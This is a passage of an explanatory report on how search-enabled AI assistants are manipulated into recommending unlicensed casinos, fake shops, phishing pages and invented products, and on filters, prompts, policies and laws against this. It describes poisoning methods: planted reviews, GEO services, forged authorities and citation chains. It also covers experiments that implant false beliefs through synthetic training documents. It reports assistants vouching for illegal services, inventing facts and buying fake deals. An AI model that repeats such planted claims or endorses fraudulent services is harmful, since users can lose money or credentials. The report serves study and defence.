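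Some chatbots added warnings, while others reassured the user. Copilot listed ten casinos without identity checks for French users but mentioned the risk of fraud and added that it did not encourage their use. Gemini wrote that people in Austria had used casinos without a local licence "for years without any problems", which comes close to vouching for them.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that "in this case" it had refused and offered factual information and lawful alternatives. This account is hard to reconcile with the Greek list, unless OpenAI was referring to a different answer. Microsoft said that Copilot draws on various websites, encourages users to review its sources and has several layers of protection. The other five companies did not comment.

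Paulo Dimas, who runs the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blamed training data. He told the reporters that illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages and that models pick up their marketing language "as a primary dialect". This is an expert's opinion, which the test could not check. One answer suggests that search was the source instead. An answer from Gemini to Polish users described casinos without verification as "a popular trend in 2026", and the reporters published their findings in early March of that year. A model could hardly have learned about a 2026 trend from older training data, though it could have made the trend up.

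KVA, a Dutch quality mark for gambling affiliates, put nine questions to ten assistants. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that every assistant named an online casino without a Dutch licence at least once. *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (2026) reports that three of them implied such casinos were legal or approved by the KSA, the Dutch gambling regulator. Checking the KSA's register would have prevented this error.

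Evans (2026), in *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved*, writes that assistants "frequently" direct users to unlicensed sites. The result for all ten assistants is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because an assistant that named an unlicensed casino in one answer in five would have an 87% chance of doing so at least once in nine questions. KVA may also have a stake in the outcome, since affiliates lose visitors when people ask an assistant instead of reading a comparison site.

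An assistant can also recommend a real, well-known service that the user can't legally use. Betting on an election is a misdemeanour in Texas, but *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that all the leading chatbots linked directly to markets where users could place such bets. One of these markets, Kalshi, had taken more than $50 million in bets on the Texas Senate race.

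### Invented products and the trade that promotes them

When experimenters invent a product and write the only pages about it, they know where an assistant got its information. These experiments therefore show cause and effect much more clearly than the casino tests, but none of the invented products was a financial scam.

The best-known example is the Apollo-9, a fictitious smart wristband that an industry insider invented for China's state broadcaster, CCTV, before its consumer rights gala on 15 March 2026. Its advertised features included "quantum entanglement sensing". China Media Project, which studies the Chinese media, says the insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. The program wrote and published reviews by imaginary customers and experts. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days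 later several were. Caixin reported just over ten fake articles and two AI models that ranked the product highly. Luo and Chen cite this exposé.

The broadcaster's international channel, CGTN (2026), also reports that providers in the ordinary trade publish large numbers of promotional articles on major platforms. GEO services are sold openly in China, and China Media Project gives prices from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for three months. The median commission for a single customer of a "Bitcoin" offer is $582.50, so one deposit could cover the cost of the cheapest subscription. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform, which would be impossible if four of its clients sold the same kind of product. The founder of one GEO company said that every business loves the service and hopes its rivals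 won't use it.

CCTV's televised demonstration showed viewers the successes but not how often the chatbots failed to mention the wristband. China Media Project also argues that Chinese officials have a political interest in the subject. They have added "AI poisoning" to older warnings about hostile foreign influence, which can serve to justify tighter control of what chatbots say. That is a good reason to be sceptical of the official framing, but the price lists and fake reviews are evidence of a real trade.

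In February 2026 a BBC journalist claimed on a single page of his own website that he was the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs, and several major AI search tools repeated it, according to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). Landymore names ChatGPT as one of them. Presumably nobody else had written about the subject, which would also be true of a newly invented trading platform. However, an assistant may well be more careful with someone's savings than with a joke about hot dogs.

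Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, ran a more thorough experiment. Makosiewicz (2025, *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*) invented Xarumei, a maker of luxury paperweights, and built it a website in about an hour. He then asked eight AI products 56 questions, many with a false premise, such as which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

In the second stage, he added an FAQ to the Xarumei site to deny various rumours. He also planted three false accounts of the company elsewhere: a glossy blog post, a Reddit discussion with a supposed insider, and an "investigation" on Medium. The three accounts contradicted one another and the official site. He then asked the same 56 questions again.

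| Assistant | With only the brand's website | After the false accounts appeared |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 53 or 54 of 56 answers correct | False details in under 7% of answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often doubted that the brand existed | False details in 37% to 39% of answers |
| Google's AI Mode | Often doubted that the brand existed | Accepted the Medium and Reddit stories |
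| Perplexity | About 40% of answers wrong | False details in 37% to 39% of answers |
| Grok 4 | Some correct answers, some large inventions | Repeated the false details as fact |
| Copilot | Coped with neutral questions, failed on leading ones | Blended all three false accounts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said the brand did not exist | Said the brand did not exist |

The Medium article was the most effective of the three. It debunked some obvious lies about Xarumei, then introduced new ones, including a founder called Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland. Gemini had earlier suspected that the brand was fictional, but now gave these details as fact. In CoinJournal's review of Trader AI, the reviewer similarly warns about fake copies of the bot before calling the "real" one legitimate. When Makosiewicz asked Grok to compare a Xarumei paperweight with Tiffany's crystal, it added, without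 being asked, that Xarumei was "a legitimate small business founded in 2021".

ChatGPT did well largely because it relied on the official website, which it cited in 84% of its answers. That is the right approach when an honest company faces false rumours, but it could be the worst one when the company is a fraudulent trading platform, because the fraudster controls the official website and can deny every complaint there. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT would be equally hard to fool about Arbionis.

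Claude may have avoided the false stories only because it never read them, since Makosiewicz believed it could not see any of the pages. The test also covered only one brand, one person graded the answers, and Ahrefs sells tools for monitoring what assistants say about brands.

ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports on a test in which Fractl, a marketing agency, placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results. The company had no website and no customers, but six of the nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Two others recommended it less often or with caveats. Only the newest model, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company. The rates were high partly because every model saw the company and had only five real alternatives. In the SearchGEO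 experiment, which used mostly real search results, even the most easily influenced model endorsed the experiment's targets in fewer than a third of cases.

Fractl also found that when it asked the same question twice, about half the recommended brands changed on several major platforms. This makes any test that asks each question once less reliable, including a worried customer's own check. An assistant that advises against a service may give a more favorable answer if the customer asks again.

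Some assistants can now make purchases as well as recommend them. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 Christmas shopping runs by nine models. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. Users of such agents may have no chance to open the links and become suspicious before the agent pays.

### Fake shops, login pages and tax refunds

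Tests of shopping questions are larger and more recent, but they mostly measure whether an assistant can recognise an impostor. Podqi, which sells protection against counterfeits, ran its test in two rounds in September 2026. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company collected 6,795 answers. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

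Podqi defined risk broadly. It counted shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster might buy later. It also counted answers that mentioned a risky site to warn about it. Of the answers with a risky site, 9% warned about it, 34% listed it without comment, and 57% recommended it, which works out to recommendations in about 5% of all answers.

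Most of the warnings came from ChatGPT, which warned the user in 24% of its risky answers. If Podqi collected the same number of answers from each assistant, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings, and Gemini and Perplexity together gave about 12, in around 3% of their risky answers. Gemini showed risky sites least often but was unlikely to warn the user when it did.

Questions about regional shops produced risky sites most often, in 16% of answers. The assistants sometimes invented a regional site for a brand that has none. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, which suggests that assistants do worse when they have less genuine material to use. The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7%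 in the second, so a figure from September may already be out of date. Google and OpenAI told reporters that they are still improving their accuracy and defences. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and conceded that perfect accuracy is impossible.

In June 2026, Netcraft, which sells protection against online fraud, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of major banks and retailers. About 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained malicious links, and Perplexity produced the most. In one answer, Copilot's first link led to a copy of the Wells Fargo login page. Even a rate of 1.7% is a concern, because these were well-known firms with real login pages and one malicious link is enough for a customer to lose a password.

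Netcraft thinks the cause of these errors is changing. In 2025 it found that 34% of the sites assistants cited did not belong to the brand in question, which it attributed mainly to invented addresses. It says the newer errors come from live pages that assistants find by searching. However, the 2025 test used assistants without web browsing, so the change may be due as much to the choice of assistants as to fraudsters' behaviour.

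A case involving cloned shops also points to search as the source. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that Ask Silver, a service that checks possible scams, found links to sites imitating the retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm in ChatGPT's shopping results. Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website for shoppers to find. OpenAI responded by removing the fake sites from its search index, which makes sense only if ChatGPT was finding them through search, although Ask Silver's Anna Jones suggested that someone had "poisoned" the language model.

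In September 2025 the consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. When the researchers asked which tax code they should be on and how to claim a refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge for the service, alongside the free government service. Which? says such companies are notorious for high fees and has seen reports that some submit fraudulent or deliberately incomplete claims.

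This evidence comes from a single question, and Which? notes that ordinary search engines have also shown advertisements for similar firms. OpenAI recommended ChatGPT's built-in search tool for researching products because it shows where the information comes from, and Perplexity did not respond. The case is still useful because the assistants had found the official source and put the paid firms beside it. A search assistant that finds a regulator's warning could likewise put a few favourable reviews beside it.

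### Were paid reviews the cause?

In the experiments with invented products, false pages clearly caused false answers. None of the tests of real casinos, shops and tax firms establishes that a paid review caused an assistant's recommendation, because the testers did not remove the promotional pages and ask again.

Paid reviews are a plausible explanation for some of the casino answers. Phrases like "perfect for competitive players" could have been copied from an affiliate's page. But assistants also produce promotional wording without such a source. When Makosiewicz asked Copilot why everyone was praising his paperweights, it described a "cult favorite", although the only published praise at the time was on the brand's own site. Promotional wording alone therefore can't show that an assistant copied a promoter.

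The fake shops and login pages need a different explanation, since a clone can deceive an assistant without a single review.

### Which assistants resisted?

Claude has the best record in these tests. It was the chatbot most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos, and different versions of it rejected Fractl's invented company and the fake Christmas deal. But Podqi, Netcraft and Which? did not test it, and Claude said Binance had a registration that the company did not have.

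The other assistants' rankings change with the task. Perplexity had the worst results for fake shops and malicious links, yet it came first in Which?'s test with 71%, ahead of ChatGPT with 64%. Gemini showed the fewest risky shops but named unlicensed casinos in every country. ChatGPT was hard to fool about paperweights but recommended ten blacklisted casinos in Greece. Several of the tests also predate the models now in use, so a ranking from one test is a poor guide to which assistant to trust about a new trading platform.

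Assistants that resist also differ in how useful their reasons are. Claude Fable 5 read about Fractl's company, looked for supporting evidence and explained why it was leaving the company out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 insisted that Xarumei did not exist, although anyone could open its website. Either answer would keep a customer from sending money to a fraudulent platform, but only the first gives a reason the customer can check.

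## Can promotional pages be removed before a model reads them?

To keep an assistant from repeating paid reviews, AI developers can remove them from the training corpus, search companies can drop them from their indexes, and governments can punish the people who pay for or publish them. A paid review misleads because of who paid for it, but the text often shows no sign of the payment, which makes all three approaches difficult.

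### Filters for the training corpus

The simplest filter is a domain blocklist, a list of websites whose pages the developer discards without reading. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) calls blocklists an efficient first safeguard, but warns that they and lists of forbidden keywords can accidentally discard a lot of data. A developer could block Coin Insider with little effect on a model's general knowledge. Blocking the Associated Press because it once carried paid releases for Bitcoin Trader would make no sense, since the model would lose AP's news reporting too. If a newspaper keeps its advertising in a separate section, a developer can block that section by its address, but this doesn't work on Medium, where paid and honest articles have similar addresses.

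The FCA's Warning List names firms rather than the sites that review them, but a developer could search the corpus for the firms' names. This would flag the reviews, along with the FCA's own warning and any newspaper investigation that names the firm, so a second check would have to decide which pages to keep. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this two-step method to keep dangerous biology out of models. In the data for the last stage of training, a keyword blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. Having a small classifier recheck the flagged documents restored nearly half of them, lowering the share removed to 4.96%.

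Classifiers can also target advertising directly. *Fanar* (2025), a paper on an Arabic-centred AI platform, reports that advertisements and SEO text passed the first two rounds of filtering, so the developers added stricter filters. One compared each page's wording with Wikipedia's, and another estimated how educational the page was. A fluent promotional review with a section on how trading works might score reasonably well on both.

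Paid reviews are also rare, so any classifier is less useful than its test scores suggest. The first row of the table assumes a corpus of 1 billion pages, including 100,000 paid reviews, and a classifier that finds 80% of the paid reviews and wrongly flags 10% of other pages. In the second row, the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of other pages. The last row assumes that 400,000 pages have a title asking whether a named service is a scam, and that 80,000 of those are paid reviews.

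| Filter | Paid reviews removed | Other pages removed | Paid reviews as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, 10% of other pages wrongly flagged | 80,000 | 100 million | 0.08% |
| Whole corpus, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 80,000 | 1 million | 7.4% |
| Only pages with a "scam or legit" title, 10% wrongly flagged | 64,000 | 32,000 | 67% |

The classifier would probably make most of its mistakes on honest reviews and other writing about money. That makes losing 100 million pages worse than losing a random sample of the same size, which might be bearable because developers already discard most of what they crawl. The third filter wrongly removes only 32,000 pages, but they are honest answers to the question a worried customer asks. It also leaves 36,000 paid reviews in the corpus.

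### Templates and disclosures

Many paid reviews come from templates, so a developer could look for pages that are nearly identical. A common method splits each page into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both pages. If this similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.8, the developer keeps only one of the pages.

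If two pages of equal length share a fraction *s* of their runs, their similarity is *s* / (2 − *s*). Two reviews that share half their text therefore score only 0.33. Reviews can fall below the threshold even when they differ only in the platform's name. Suppose a 1,000-word review mentions the name 30 times. Each mention falls within five runs, so a new name changes about 150 of the roughly 1,000 runs. *s* is then 0.85, and the similarity is 0.74.

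A developer could detect promotional pages that differ only in the product name by replacing every product name with the same placeholder before comparing pages. But the FCA's warnings about different firms are also much alike apart from the names and contact details, so the same filter might reduce thousands of warnings to one. Removing duplicates also doesn't catch promotional comments on otherwise different pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that removing duplicates made no difference to how many pages with planted comments survived.

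A developer could also collect pages that disclose advertising with phrases such as "sponsored" or "our collaboration with", and use them to train a classifier to recognise similar pages that have no disclosure. Google gives sites a clearer label, a "sponsored" tag in the code of paid links, but the developer has to read it before software strips the code from the page.

Honest publishers are more likely to disclose their commissions, so a filter trained on disclosures might delete a careful consumer site that declares them and keep a review whose publisher hides them. Publishers who want AI models to learn from their pages would then have a reason to stop disclosing.

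### Deleting the pages or labelling them

If a filter removed every paid review from a model's training data, the model might be easier to fool when a search returned one. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that training models on more toxic text made them better at recognising toxicity. Those models produced more toxic text at first, but further training corrected them more easily, although too much toxic text could reverse that benefit.

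This may not carry over to paid reviews, because toxicity is visible in the words, while a paid review can be worded much like an honest one. A model that reads a thousand paid reviews without any sign of who paid for them may learn only that trading platforms tend to be good.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works better for specialised knowledge than for behaviour such as toxicity. The claim that Arbionis complies with regulations is a specific supposed fact that a model could hardly work out from other text, so deleting the reviews should keep the model from learning it. The general style of a paid review is a much broader pattern, which the model could still learn from pages the filter missed. However, the paper's filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompts, so filtering the corpus would not protect a search assistant that retrieves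 the same review.

The alternative is to keep the pages and label them by source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each page's web address in front of its text for most of training, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters all improved. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labels for a page's quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference to training speed.

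The first of these studies also replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that addresses mainly help the model group pages from the same source. This could help a model learn that forty reviews on one site are not independent. But the Arbionis reviews were on several unrelated domains, so they would have had several different labels. A label for the owner or payer would be more useful, but developers don't know who that is.

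Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts. People checking for a scam may ask questions as short as "Is Arbionis legit?"

A label doesn't necessarily stop a model from believing the page, either. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter model false beliefs by training it on documents written by another model. The beliefs typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference. A notice at the top of each document declaring it false reduced belief only in absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity. One of the more plausible claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices related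 to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a failing trading program, the model built this theory into the code and cited its imaginary discoverer.

*LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes a similar result, in which models learned the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran was a champion sprinter. Models kept such beliefs even when the training documents contained repeated denials or appeared to come from a debunked conspiracy website. Corrections that named the real winner worked better, but the models still expressed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time on average. Labelling a review "advertisement" may therefore have little effect. Adding "the Swedish regulator could not establish that Arbionis is a real company" should help more, but that requires a regulator to have investigated the platform first.

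Models can still learn to discount a source. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. In those experiments, other training text confirmed what the reliable sources said and contradicted the unreliable ones. Slocum and colleagues' documents contained no such evidence of reliability, which may explain the different results.

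A developer could create a track record for review sites by keeping their old reviews, labelled by site, and adding the warnings that regulators later issued about the same platforms. To test this, researchers could train three copies of a model: one without the reviews, one with unlabelled reviews, and one with labelled reviews and the warnings. They would give each copy a new paid review of an invented platform and ask whether the platform was legitimate. If the third copy were the most sceptical, labelling would be better than deletion. Its training data should also include some honest reviews of authorised firms, or it might learn to distrust every review.

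### What Google prohibits

Search companies can act much faster than model developers, and Google's spam policies already cover most of the methods described so far:

| Google's policy | What it prohibits | What it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Site reputation | Third-party pages placed on a site mainly to use its ranking | A trading review on a university's subdomain |
| Scaled content abuse | Large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, however the publisher creates them | AI-written casino articles |
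| Thin affiliation | Affiliate pages that copy the seller's text or repeat a template without adding anything | The same review on several domains |
| Expired domain abuse | Buying a lapsed web address and filling it with worthless content in order to rank | Trading reviews at a defunct firm's address |
| Scam and fraud | Impersonating a business or deliberately giving false information about one | A review that invents a licence |

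In May 2026 Google clarified that these policies also apply to the AI answers in its search results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change added no new rules. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses in Google Search". The policies don't bind other companies' assistants, which may still retrieve a page that Google has penalised.

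The site reputation policy also exempts press release sites, so the paid releases for Bitcoin Trader on AP's website might be allowed. Google requires publishers to tag paid links in such releases so that the links don't improve the advertiser's ranking, but the text can mislead a reader or an assistant even if they don't follow any link.

Enforcement is the weaker part. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, and promoters pay for that presumption. A human reviewer can overrule it with a penalty, which Google calls a manual action, but Google describes the occasions for such reviews as "rare". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining site reputation abuse*, cites one practitioner's estimate that a place on a strong site costs from $600 to more than $2,000. If a $500 review needs about 610 readers to pay for itself, as estimated earlier, a $2,000 one needs about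 2,450. The promoter loses money on the page only if the penalty arrives before that many people have read it. Some operators, such as Clickout Media, abandon a penalised site and move on.

### The European Commission's inquiry

Google announced the site reputation policy in March 2024 and began enforcing it in May. Coupon sections of CNN, USA Today and the Los Angeles Times soon stopped ranking, according to Rijo. Publishers complained that Google was punishing them for ordinary business. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that news organisations routinely earn money from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and that a penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight.

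In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest technology companies. The act requires Google to give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy*. The Commission was concerned that the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025).

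Google called the investigation misguided. Its chief scientist for search, Pandu Nayak, described the deals as "a pay-to-play scheme designed to fool our ranking systems and users". That description fits a casino page on a medical site, but it is harsh on a newspaper that openly runs a coupon section with a partner and answers readers' complaints about it. Google's current guidance accepts the newspaper's arrangement.

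By May 2026 Google had offered the Commission changes, according to The Next Web (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then announced that from 30 August these penalties would no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google may instead treat part of a site as separate, so that over time it ranks independently of its host. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) compares this to withdrawing a subsidy, because the page loses the advantage it got from its host but Google doesn't push it any lower. Google still objects that applying the DMA too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

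The Commission welcomed what its spokesman called the "repeal" of the policy and promised to monitor the replacement, according to Outlook Business' *Google tweaks search spam rules in Europe after EU antitrust probe*. A company that breaches the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its global turnover. In early November, *Google-Mails* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Google was telling previously penalised sites that their penalties no longer applied in the EEA. The Commission does not appear to have announced that it has formally closed the case.

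The change makes Google's results a little less safe for the person in Dublin who asks about Arbionis. If Google penalised the review on the Bournemouth University subdomain, the penalty would affect search results in London but not in Dublin. In Dublin, Google could separate the subdomain from the rest of the university's site, but according to its guidance, this isn't automatic and the pages don't immediately lose the host's ranking advantage.

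Separation also does little about an invented name. Google says separation lets casino pages compete with other casino pages, so a review of Arbionis would presumably compete with other reviews of Arbionis. If promoters wrote all of those reviews, separation could change their order, but there would be no honest review to show. Google's other spam policies still apply in Europe, so Google could instead remove the pages as fraudulent or mass-produced.

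The guidance for reviewers would make the Arbionis page fairly easy to judge, but someone at Google has to look at it first. Reviewers consider whether a page matches the host's design and quality, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether nearly identical text appears on other sites. The Arbionis review has no named author, and whole paragraphs of it appear elsewhere.

### Who is legally liable?

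A search penalty reduces the publisher's traffic, while the law can also apply to the service that paid. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited businesses from writing, selling or knowingly buying fake customer reviews, and from passing off a review site they control as independent. Each violation can cost more than $50,000. The rule defines a consumer review as something a customer, or supposed customer, submits to a review site, so an article like Coin Insider's may not count as one. A false first-person account of depositing €250 could still count as a fake testimonial.

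The FTC's older powers against deceptive advertising fit paid review pages better. Anyone with a financial connection to a product they recommend has to disclose it clearly, and the FTC can pursue the advertiser, the reviewer and any agency between them. In 2020 the FTC settled a case alleging that LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, had sold positions in rankings it advertised as objective. LendEDU paid $350,000.

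Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 defines reviews more broadly. Since April 2025 it has banned fake reviews and paid reviews that conceal the payment. The ban covers people who write or commission such reviews and publishers who fail to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover without going to court.

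Britain also restricts financial promotions, and this may be the most useful law against unlicensed platforms. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is a crime in the course of business to invite or induce people to invest, unless the FCA has authorised the promoter or an authorised firm has approved the text. Some promotions are exempt, including certain journalism. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The law has covered most cryptocurrencies since October 2023, and it applies to foreign web pages that can have an effect in Britain. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a review is false or that the platform is a fraud, so even an accurate review could break the law if it has a "Register Now" button.

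The FCA has used this law against people other than the operators of a scheme. In May 2024 it charged nine people in a case about an unauthorised currency-trading scheme that influencers had promoted on social media. Those defendants were identifiable and had a public following, but an anonymous reviewer with a foreign web host is much harder to find. A fine of 10% of turnover also does little to deter a company that will change its name within a year.

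*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that China had no specific rules on GEO in March 2026, when state television used the fictitious Apollo-9 wristband to expose abuse of the practice. False advertising was already illegal, and since 2023 China has required an "advertisement" label on product reviews that include a shopping link. But a GEO vendor who writes for AI models can avoid this rule by leaving out the link. The market regulator has made AI-generated advertising one of its priorities. Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China wants a law against deliberately polluting AI data sources, along with a "white list" of trusted ones. A white list would keep out most paid reviews, but it would also exclude small sites where victims describe what happened to them.

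The table gives a simplified view of who can be liable:

| Law | Service that pays | Affiliate or GEO vendor | Publisher | AI company that repeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on fake reviews | Yes | Yes, for writing or selling them | Usually not for merely hosting them | No specific duty |
| US law on undisclosed advertising | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is paid for its verdict | Unsettled |
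| UK ban on fake and secretly paid reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes, including for lack of reasonable precautions | Unsettled |
| UK limits on financial promotions | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Unsettled |
| Chinese advertising law | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some circumstances | No GEO-specific duty in March 2026 |

The last column is uncertain because legislators wrote most of these laws with human publishers in mind. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most liability for what other people post, so it is a poor fit for an assistant that writes its own answer. British law exempts a "mere conduit" that passes on a promotion without choosing or changing it, but a search assistant does both. A prosecutor would still have to show that the answer was an invitation to invest and not just information. "Reviewers describe Arbionis as legitimate"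 probably isn't an invitation, but adding a sign-up link and advice to start with €250 would bring it much closer.

Regulators have also been cautious about tools that help people write reviews. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce unlimited detailed reviews from very little information, but it set aside its order against the company in December 2025.

### Deleted pages and new names

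None of these measures works immediately. Suppose a review appears in January, a crawler copies it in February, and a regulator persuades the host to delete it in April. A model trained on the February copy might come out in the autumn and stay in use for a year or more. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so another developer could train on the same review years later. Neither Google's penalties nor the host's deletion removes those copies.

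One advantage of using older training data is that regulators have had time to investigate. Before each new training run, a developer can compare old pages with the latest warning lists. A check in June 2025 could have found the Swedish notice about Arbionis, and one in August 2026 could have found the Irish notice as well.

A search assistant may read a review before any list mentions the platform. If a regulator later adds the platform's name, search companies can remove the pages that contain it, but by then the operator may be using another name.

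## Can an assistant tell a reliable source from a paid one?

Filters and penalties miss some paid reviews, so a search assistant will sometimes retrieve several of them. The assistant, or the software that fetches its pages, can still decide how much weight to give each one. Most methods compare pages with one another, so they work best when the search has also found honest reviews of the platform. If a promoter wrote everything the search found, the assistant needs a source that the promoter can't write, such as a regulator's register.

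### Ranking sources by type

The simplest method is to score each type of publisher for reliability and give more weight to pages from high-scoring publishers. Many models already behave as if they used such scores. When Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources, the models tended to favor government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

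A search system can rank results before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested software that sorted results partly by reliability scores that the researchers set by hand. The test used only 120 documents and ten queries, and the scores made the results worse on two of the queries. The test was also easier than the real problem, because the misleading documents were accurately labeled as unreliable types of source.

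No promoter would supply such a label. If the software looked only at the domain, the Arbionis review on a Bournemouth University subdomain would get the university's score, and the paid releases for Bitcoin Trader would get the Associated Press's. The software would have to work out who wrote each page, which is much harder. Many other promotional pages are on sites of middling reputation, such as Medium. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests AI agents on artificial websites, left out middling sites because models in pilot tests had so much trouble telling them from good or bad ones.

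### Telling the model to check its sources

A developer can also put a warning in the model's instructions. The SearchGEO paper, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested this on three models. The prompt ranked evidence in five levels and told the model to check that a site's address was genuine, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. In a separate condition, the paper tested the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, with its standard instructions and tools.

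The table shows how often each model endorsed the planted target:

| Model | Manipulation | No defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | All types | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One forged authority | 27.3% | 25.0% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Three pages that agree | 72.7% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Citation chain | 65.9% | 68.2% | 79.5% |
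| DeepSeek V4 Flash | All types | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | One forged authority | 22.7% | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Three pages that agree | 34.1% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Citation chain | 61.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | All types | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | One forged authority | 25.0% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Three pages that agree | 29.5% | 6.8% | 18.2% |
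| MiniMax M2.7 | Citation chain | 45.5% | 25.0% | 43.2% |

The prompt helped all three models overall, but it did not help Gemini 3 Flash against the citation chain, where endorsements rose from 29 to 30 of 44 questions. This may be partly because the prompt required two or three independent sources. The chain consisted of three pages, so a model that counted them without checking where they came from would have treated the requirement as met.

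OpenClaw made Gemini 3 Flash much worse against forged institutions, with 26 endorsements instead of 12, although it made the other two models better. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused this. They also had to add an instruction to search, because without it Gemini 3 Flash searched in only 29% of cases. A developer who has tested a model on its own therefore can't assume it will be as careful inside a framework.

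### Looking for signs of payment

A disclosure, a commission link or a sign-up form suggests that someone pays the publisher. Simple rules are good at finding plain disclosures such as "#ad" but struggle with unusual ones, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025). These rules could easily miss a phrase like "our collaboration with Botaratrex". Other publishers disclose nothing. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* cites an estimate that 17.7% of influencers' posts without a sponsorship declaration are sponsored.

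In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied advertisements written to look like articles, which they reached through ads on one in three of the news sites they checked. The advertisers often used the size, colour and placement of the text to make legal disclaimers hard to notice. An assistant that reads only the words has an advantage over people here, because small type makes no difference to it. But these pages were longer than ordinary news articles, so trimming the text could still remove a disclaimer in the footer.

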